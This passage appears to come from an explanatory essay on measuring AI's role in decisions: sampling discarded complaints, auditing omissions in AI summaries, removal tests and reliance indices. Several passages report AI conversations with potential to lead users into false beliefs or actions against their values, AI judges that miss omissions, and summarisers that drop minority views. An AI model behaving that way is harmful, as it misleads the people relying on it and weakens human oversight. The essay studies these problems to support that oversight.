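Suppose 200 people apply, ten make the AI system's cut-off and the hiring manager picks one of them. The AI system made 190 of the 199 rejections, or 95%. An office could easily report this share, which would be more informative than saying that a human makes every hiring decision.

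Brännström and colleagues list the questions that each person involved should be able to answer. Before the tool arrives, recruiters can say whether a candidate meets the criteria. In the deepest installation, they cannot say this about anyone the tool has excluded, and can say it only partly about the rest. They also can no longer verify that the process treated excluded candidates consistently. Recruiters and hiring managers used to score candidates from their CVs, but the tool is designed to score them without CVs. That might reduce some kinds of bias, but it also means that an applicant with an excellent CV and a poor chat interview could be excluded before anyone reads the CV.

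Keeping a selection meeting helps, but perhaps not much. The staff may accept the ranking because doing so takes no effort, while overriding it means going through a candidate's detailed scores. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the model shows who could be excluded without being seen, but not how many good candidates would be excluded that way.

### Sampling the discarded complaints

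Lawyers use elusion testing to measure what a selection process missed. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often helps find them among hundreds of thousands. The other side can't see what the software discarded, so the side handing over the documents reviews a random sample of the rejected ones, typically between 1,000 and 2,400 according to the law firm Sidley.

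Court papers published by FindLaw describe one such test, in a 2023 dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the full set of discarded documents would contain about 490 relevant ones. But because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800.

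The same method works for the residents' complaints. Suppose 10,000 arrive in five days, and the ministry has set its AI classifier to pass on only those that suggest the water is making people ill. The classifier passes on 40, and a person who reads them finds 30 relevant. The classifier looks good to the adviser, since three-quarters of the complaints it passes on are relevant.

The person then reads 500 of the 9,960 discarded complaints, chosen at random, and finds that 10 of them (2%) are relevant. The estimates are

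missed complaints ≈ 9,960 × 10/500 ≈ 199,

recall ≈ 30 / (30 + 199) ≈ 13%,

where recall is the share of all relevant complaints that the classifier passed on. Chance could have put a few more or a few less than ten in the sample. A standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.96% to 3.65%, which corresponds to between 96 and 363 missed complaints and a recall between 8% and 24%. That is a wide range, but even its top end is poor.

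Checking the 40 more carefully could not have revealed this. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the selected items alone cannot put any useful limit on what a selection process missed. The proof compares a case where every discarded item is irrelevant with one where every discarded item is relevant. The selected items look the same in both, so nobody can tell the cases apart without examining discarded items.

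Somebody should still read the 40. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that auditors who sample only the discards can overestimate recall. If the ministry had assumed that all 40 were relevant, it would have calculated a recall of 17%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that the classifier must be final before the audit. If the ministry uses the ten missed complaints to improve the classifier, it can't certify the new version with the old sample, and someone has to read a fresh one.

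A sample check can find no wrongly excluded records even when many exist. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of how researchers design AI benchmarks, checked 200 of the 980,323 records that its selection process had excluded and found none that belonged in the study. But if 1.5% of the excluded records had belonged there, a sample of 200 would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of containing none of them. The result is therefore compatible with about 14,600 missed records, almost as many as the 14,767 that the study included. The paper reports the counts only as results for the sample.

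Ruling out small numbers of misses takes a lot of reading. If ten relevant complaints remained among the 9,960, the ministry would have to read about 2,600 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Halving the number of misses it will tolerate roughly doubles the reading.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Recall also depends on who reads the sample. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test of an AI review tool on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 and judged 73 of them relevant. The tool had selected 88% of those 73 (interval 78% to 94%), while an older process that combined machine learning with junior lawyers had selected 64%.

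The older process was at a disadvantage because the junior lawyers disagreed with the expert. They had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they considered relevant. They agreed on only 32% of the documents that either judged relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite other comparisons between professional reviewers in which this overlap was between 16% and 35%. Even when a single archivist later repeated the same work, the overlap was only 60% to 81%. When Cormack and Grossman compared the two processes on the same task, most of the AI tool's advantage disappeared.

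In the water case, a strict reader might find only 6 relevant complaints in the sample of 500, and a generous one might find 16. Even if they agreed on the 30 that the classifier passed on, the estimated recall would be 20% for the strict reader and 9% for the generous one. They might disagree, for example, about whether a complaint that the water "tastes odd and the dog won't touch it" suggests that it is making people ill. The ministry should write down how to treat such complaints before anyone opens the sample, have two people read the same 500 complaints separately, and publish both results.

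### Rare complaints and missing ones

Recall counts every relevant complaint equally, so a classifier could score 95% and still discard the most important one, such as a report of a lorry emptying chemicals into the reservoir. A random sample of 500 would probably miss that report too. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which recommends ways to assess AI screening of research papers, proposes that the people affected agree in advance on how much "Lost Evidence" is acceptable, based on the consequences of missing it. That is sensible, but a percentage limit would still count the chemical report the same as a complaint about an upset stomach.

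Planting test cases works better for rare events. Staff could write ten realistic complaints about chemical dumping, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the classifier passes on. If it discards nine, the ministry has found a dangerous gap without reading thousands of complaints. However, staff can test only for dangers they have thought of.

Another option is to run a second AI system over the discarded items and read only those it would have kept. In a small example from *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a later AI run kept 13 of the 209 research records that four workflows had all discarded. Eleven of the 13 were clearly irrelevant, but two deserved a full reading. This method takes much less time than random sampling, but it can't rule out further omissions, since two models may overlook the same items.

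None of these methods can recover information that nobody recorded. Suppose a chatbot answers the water company's hotline, advises callers with cloudy water to run the tap for ten minutes, and logs a complaint only if they insist. The unlogged complaints are not among the 9,960, so no sample of the discards will contain them. The ministry would need a source outside the system. It could phone 300 households at random and ask whether they had reported a problem. If 30 say they had but only 12 of their reports are on file, about 60% of complaints never reached the classifier.

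### What AI summaries leave out

An AI summary also selects evidence, and omissions seem to be its most common serious fault. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can compare a summary with the patient's record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. But in another evaluation, of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, 47% of summaries left out something important and 42% contained something invented.

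Lin and colleagues built a detector for such omissions. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes a doctor would reflect in the summary. For a new AI summary, the detector takes the 100 sentences the model ranks highest and uses a language model to check whether the summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each of 25 admissions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per admission as clinically meaningful. The clinicians did not review doctors' own summaries in the same way, so the figure doesn't show that AI leaves out more than doctors do.

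A ministry could train a similar detector on briefings that its staff wrote before they had AI. However, the detector would miss omissions that the staff also made. If they always ignored residents' complaints, it would not flag a briefing that left those complaints out.

Asking a language model whether a summary has left anything out is easier but unreliable. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and removed, added or altered a fact. They asked AI judges to score the damaged and intact versions against a transcript. The judges gave the damaged note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

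The likely reason is that an omission leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026). Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their two versions of this method still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarm rates of 3% and 6%, so a ministry that relied on such a check would miss most omissions.

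Summaries may not omit opinions at random either. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *DOCKET* (2026) found a related bias when language models wrote feedback on proposed American regulations. About 60% of their claims concerned procedure, against 16% of the claims in people's comments, and only 0.8% drew on personal experience. Writing comments is a different task from summarising them, but the paper warns that a summariser with the same bias would give officials a legal reading they already had. In the water case, such a summariser might keep a complaint about the ministry's late reply and drop the one from a mother whose children were sick after drinking tap water.

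People leave things out too. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, every note differed materially from its transcript, and in one collection more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. AI can also find far more than the search methods it replaces. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a deep research system found about ten times as large a share of the relevant papers as an ordinary keyword search did. It measured this against the papers that human authors had cited, though it argues that those citation lists are an unreliable standard.

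The ministry should therefore compare its classifier with what it would do without one. If the estimates are right, about 229 of the 10,000 complaints are relevant. A clerk with time to read 500 at random would find 11 or 12 of them, while the classifier, despite its poor recall, found 30. But the clerk's smaller set would be a fair sample of what residents are reporting, whereas the classifier's 30 might all come from people who described their symptoms in similar words.

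## Does a high figure mean that AI is steering the decision?

A mediation share measures how much information AI handled, but not whether that helped or harmed the person making the decision. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, raises this objection to many proposals for tracking AI's growing role. It points out that everybody could have AI write all their code without losing power in any important sense. Many people would even welcome the figure as a sign that AI was doing a lot of useful work.

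The objection applies to the public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence*. Its makers worry about the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and they present their metrics as signs of AI's influence over important functions of society. But any count of users or automated tasks would rise just as much whether officials had stopped thinking for themselves or had started using AI to check their advisers' claims. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for more relevant indicators: how often AI shapes consequential decisions, and how much influence people retain.

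Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure AI's effect on people separately from the amount of use. It had a model rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments they didn't really hold, or to actions that went against their values. Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Education and careers came up in about 38% of conversations, but the rate of disempowering potential in those conversations was under 1%. Relationships and lifestyle came up in under 8%, with a rate of about 9.5%. The rate for legal and government topics was about 3%. Ranking subjects by volume of use would therefore have been a poor guide to risk. However, these were consumers' conversations, and Anthropic could rarely see what users did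 afterwards.

The LessWrong post suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, which is easy but could mislead. Claude users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than usual. Ratings fell below normal when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted, but stayed high when they had acted on a false belief. A minister who believed a mistaken AI summary would presumably be satisfied with it too.

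### Two briefings about the water

Under the any-step rule, seven of the ten statements in the water briefing passed through AI. Suppose the inspector, who made one of the other three, says the plant's chlorine pump has failed. The minister issues the boil-water notice because of that statement and would have done so without the other nine. The mediation share is 70%, but AI had no influence on the decision.

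In another briefing, nine statements come from people alone and leave the minister undecided. The tenth comes from an AI system that has found a cluster of stomach complaints in the eastern district, and it persuades the minister to issue the notice. The share is only 10%, but the minister would not have issued the notice without AI.

That influence may have been entirely good. If the cluster was real, the AI system protected people, and a minister who ignored it would have been more independent but less well informed.

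Only a share of zero is conclusive. If AI touched none of the inputs, including the question and the choice of evidence, it can't have influenced the decision through the briefing. Any higher figure, even a small one, is compatible with anything from no influence to AI having determined the decision.

### A limit on what one channel can carry

There is still a good reason to worry when everything about a subject reaches the minister through one AI system. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from the mathematics of communication, implies that nobody can learn more about an event from a summary of a report than the report itself contained. If *X* is the state of the water, *Y* the technician's report and *Z* an AI summary based only on that report, then

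*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In the words of *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it."

Suppose the water is equally likely to be safe or contaminated, and the technician's report is right 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the water, where 1 bit would remove all doubt. If the summary randomly reverses the report's finding 10% of the time, it is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. If an adviser who knows nothing else about the water rewrites the summary, or a second AI system polishes it, the new version can't carry more than 0.32 bits. Any details they add won't be evidence about the water. To learn more, the minister has to bypass the summary, for example by calling the technician.

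Information also disappears when different messages turn into the same one. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts from one AI system to the next. Texts that had differed in certainty, emotion and balance converged on moderate confidence and an analytical tone, and hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out. If a nearly certain report and a doubtful one end up sounding alike, later readers can't tell which was which. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible but remembered fewer of the facts.

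The inequality concerns how much information survives a channel, and it applies equally to human and AI handlers. It doesn't show whether the channel is biased. A summariser that always reversed the technician's finding would lose no information in the mathematical sense, because a minister who knew about the reversal could undo it. A minister who didn't know would be wrong 90% of the time. A summariser that makes random mistakes loses information without favouring either answer.

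The theorem also assumes an ideal reader. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) states it as a result about decisions: adding noise to the evidence can't improve the best result that a decision-maker could achieve with it. The paper shows that this still holds for a decision-maker who has to follow fair rules. But a minister with only ten minutes to read has a different limitation, and may well learn more from a summary than from the full 400-page file, even though the file contains more information.

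### Taking the AI away

The direct way to measure influence is to remove or change what the AI supplies, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can make the same decision afresh under both conditions, so researchers randomly assign cases to the two conditions and compare the decisions in each group.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this with real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released or only sign a bond. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment, which is much simpler than a language model, recommends one or the other, mainly from the person's age and criminal history. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

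The decision matched the formula's recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge had seen it and in 69.9% of cases where the judge had not. Showing the judge the recommendation therefore increased agreement by a net 5.6 percentage points or so, with a standard error of 2.0, which is far less than the three-quarters of decisions that the 75.5% figure might suggest.

Even this effect doesn't show up in the total number of cash bail decisions. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge required cash in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. But when the formula recommended cash, showing the recommendation raised the rate from 43% to 52%, and when it recommended a signature, showing it lowered the rate from 15% to 11%. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found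 little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the formula made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person who had to pay cash would have behaved after signing a bond instead. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to work around this and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

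AI can also change how work gets done without changing the result. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, access to an AI assistant cut the time staff took to identify a problem by 8.2% and slightly raised customers' ratings. It had almost no effect on how many customers asked for help again within three days.

A ministry that tried a removal test would have to remove AI early enough in the chain. If it only took the AI summary off the minister's desk, the adviser's memo would still contain the sentence copied from the summary. The ministry would also have to decide what "everything else fixed" means. If the adviser knows the summariser is off and makes an extra call to the hospital, the test measures how well the office copes without AI. If the adviser doesn't know and writes the usual memo, the test measures what the summary adds to an otherwise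 normal briefing. Both results are useful, but they could differ a lot.

### Agreement, reliance and influence

Researchers who study AI advice have developed measures that are more precise than agreement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

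*γ* = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own).

Reliance is measured only on cases where the person and the AI system initially disagree, because when they agree, the final decision doesn't show whom the person followed. If an adviser and an AI system disagree about 40 notices and the adviser switches to the AI's answer on 10, reliance is 25%, no matter how many others they agreed on.

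Guo and colleagues also separate two ways people lose accuracy. They can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they can follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. In one experiment the researchers reanalysed, people answering law school admission questions followed the AI's advice too often, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. A ministry that responded to a high reliance figure by telling staff to trust AI less could therefore miss the main problem.

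Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, measure influence by recording decisions before and after people see the AI's advice. Their Influence Index is the agreement between the final decision and the AI, minus the agreement between the first decision and the AI, with both figures corrected for matches that chance would produce. They applied it to several medical studies, two of which had nearly the same rate of agreement:

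| Measure | Knee MRI scans | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Decisions that people changed to match the AI | 3% | 19% |
| Influence Index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The radiologists who read the MRI scans mostly agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same answer. The AI probably still had some influence on them, because the MRI index is slightly above zero, between 0.03 and 0.18, when Campagner and colleagues calculate it for separate groups of radiologists. The orthopaedists who read the X-rays changed their minds much more often, but that study was small, with seven doctors and twelve images.

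For numerical decisions, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moved from their initial figure toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Suppose a minister planned to give two days' notice, read an AI recommendation of six days and settled on five. The minister moved three of the four days toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75.

Campagner and colleagues also count changes in confidence as influence. An AI summary that made a hesitant minister confident in the same decision would have an effect, because a confident minister is less likely to reverse the notice when new results arrive. A removal test that recorded only the decision would miss that effect.

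All the before-and-after measures need a first judgment that doesn't depend on AI. A radiologist can form one by looking at the scan, but a minister usually has no opinion about the water before reading the briefing. If AI helped to produce that briefing, the "before" measurement already includes its influence. To avoid this, the ministry would have to give the minister the human-written material first, ask for a provisional decision, and then hand over the AI summary. Even then, people may stick to an answer they have written down, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it normally is.

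### Decisions that come up too rarely

Randomised tests need many similar cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the bail trial, a ministry would need about 1,000 decisions with AI and 1,000 without. At ten boil-water decisions a year, that would take 200 years. Detecting a much larger effect, such as AI raising the share of notices issued from 50% to 80%, would take about 72 decisions, or seven years, and the ministry would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Officials may also refuse, with good reason, to randomly withhold a possible warning about contaminated water.

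Simulations avoid the ethical problem, but they can still produce too few cases. *The Prompt War* (2025) notes that researchers can't run wargames involving AI often enough to isolate what drives the AI's decisions. It instead gives an AI model short scenarios about military intervention, varying seven factors that include expected casualties and public support. This works because a researcher can put hundreds of versions to a model in separate sessions, whereas a minister would remember earlier versions and lose patience.

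Researchers can also study many people making a simpler decision. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. After each answer, most cadets received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst, a difference that chance could easily explain. What cadets were told about the adviser's testing mattered more. They switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The paper's summary table gives an overall switching rate about twice as high, so the comparisons are safer to rely on than the rates themselves. Identifying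 aircraft is also very different from deciding whether to board a Chinese ship.

For a single important decision, the most practical test may be to have a second person make it too. A deputy minister could receive only the material that had not passed through AI and record a decision before talking to the minister. If the deputy repeatedly chose differently, the ministry would have reason to examine what the AI had added. The two might disagree even with the same information, so the ministry would first need to know how often they differ when they read the same briefing.

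Another option is to test whether the minister checks anything. The LessWrong post proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. In a drill, staff could put an obvious error into an AI summary, such as a bacteria count a thousand times too high. If the minister approved the summary, the drill would show that the signature adds little protection. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* thinks such tests would catch many failures but focus on the ones people expect. They would also miss institutional problems, such as an official who notices the error but keeps quiet for fear of legal liability.

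### Compared with whom?

A removal test is fairer if it compares an AI summary with the one a person would have written, rather than with no summary. An office without AI would still have staff who select, summarise and make mistakes.

Human advisers can have enormous influence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In such a court, removing the prosecutor's advice might change far more decisions than removing the AI's. However, the evidence comes mostly from American courts and simple scoring formulas, and a fluent language model might be more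 persuasive.

Unaided judgment isn't always a high standard either. According to the same review, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of failing to appear or being arrested again almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it was more consistent.

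AI can also help a decision-maker see more, for example when residents send more complaints than any clerk could read. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) models a firm with two workers and shows that the firm can do at least as well with an AI intermediary as with direct communication between the workers. This is because the firm can always set the AI to reveal nothing, which reproduces direct communication. In some cases the firm learns more about the overall situation but less about what each worker wants, and the workers can end up worse off. The result assumes that the firm designs the AI to serve its own interests, which may not be true of a ministry that buys a standard product.

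The best reply to this defence of AI is that a model used everywhere can make the same error everywhere. Suppose 100 towns have contaminated water, and each has an adviser with a 5% chance of missing the signs. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, about five towns miss the contamination, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in a million. If every town instead uses the same AI system, which also has a 5% chance of missing the contamination but for a reason that applies to all of them, there is a 5% chance that every town misses it and a 95% chance that none does. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, and the adviser and the AI system would look equally good in any one town's removal test.

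Real cases lie between these extremes. Human advisers who attended the same training course share blind spots, and models from different companies make many of the same errors. But models also differ from each other. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's model leaned towards optimism, while Anthropic's managed escalation more like a sophisticated human leader. A government that put either model in every ministry would spread that model's tendency to all of them. Once somebody finds a shared error, though, the supplier may be able to correct it in every town at once, which is much faster than retraining 100 advisers.

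### When the figure becomes a target

A mediation share may be accurate until somebody rewards people for changing it. This has already happened with figures for AI use at technology companies. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to Futurism, which cites the Financial Times. It also ranked employees by how many tokens (small pieces of text that AI models process) they consumed. Staff responded by giving the company's AI agent unnecessary work. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon told employees the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway.

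A Meta employee built a similar ranking for about 85,000 workers. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker, far more text than anyone could read in a month. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasted tokens to meet such targets.

These employees were trying to look as if they used AI more. A ministry that promised to keep its mediation share below 50% would encourage staff to hide their AI use, which they already have a reason to do because readers trust work less when its author admits to using AI. The adviser could retype the AI summary into the memo to get round the document rule. Staff could also stop labelling AI drafts or, if the rules exempt spelling correction, describe a complete rewrite as that. An auditor can catch some of this by comparing finished briefings with the summariser's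 logs.

AI-free paths are just as easy to fake. The ministry's diagram might show a weekly call from the hospital director to the adviser, but the call may last only twenty seconds, or the director may read the figures from an AI dashboard. The auditor could check by asking the adviser what the last three calls added to the briefing and asking the director where the information came from.

Staff can also meet a target honestly and leave the minister worse informed. Suppose they drop the three statements about residents' complaints, all of which passed through AI. The any-step share falls from 70% (7 of 10) to 57% (4 of 7), the no-path share falls from 30% to zero, and the proportion of reported observations with an AI-free path rises from 75% to 100%. All three figures improve because the minister no longer hears from residents. The effective number of observations, calculated from squared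 shares, would show the loss because it falls from 3.57 to 2.58. A ministry that sets a target for any of the first three figures should therefore publish this one as well.
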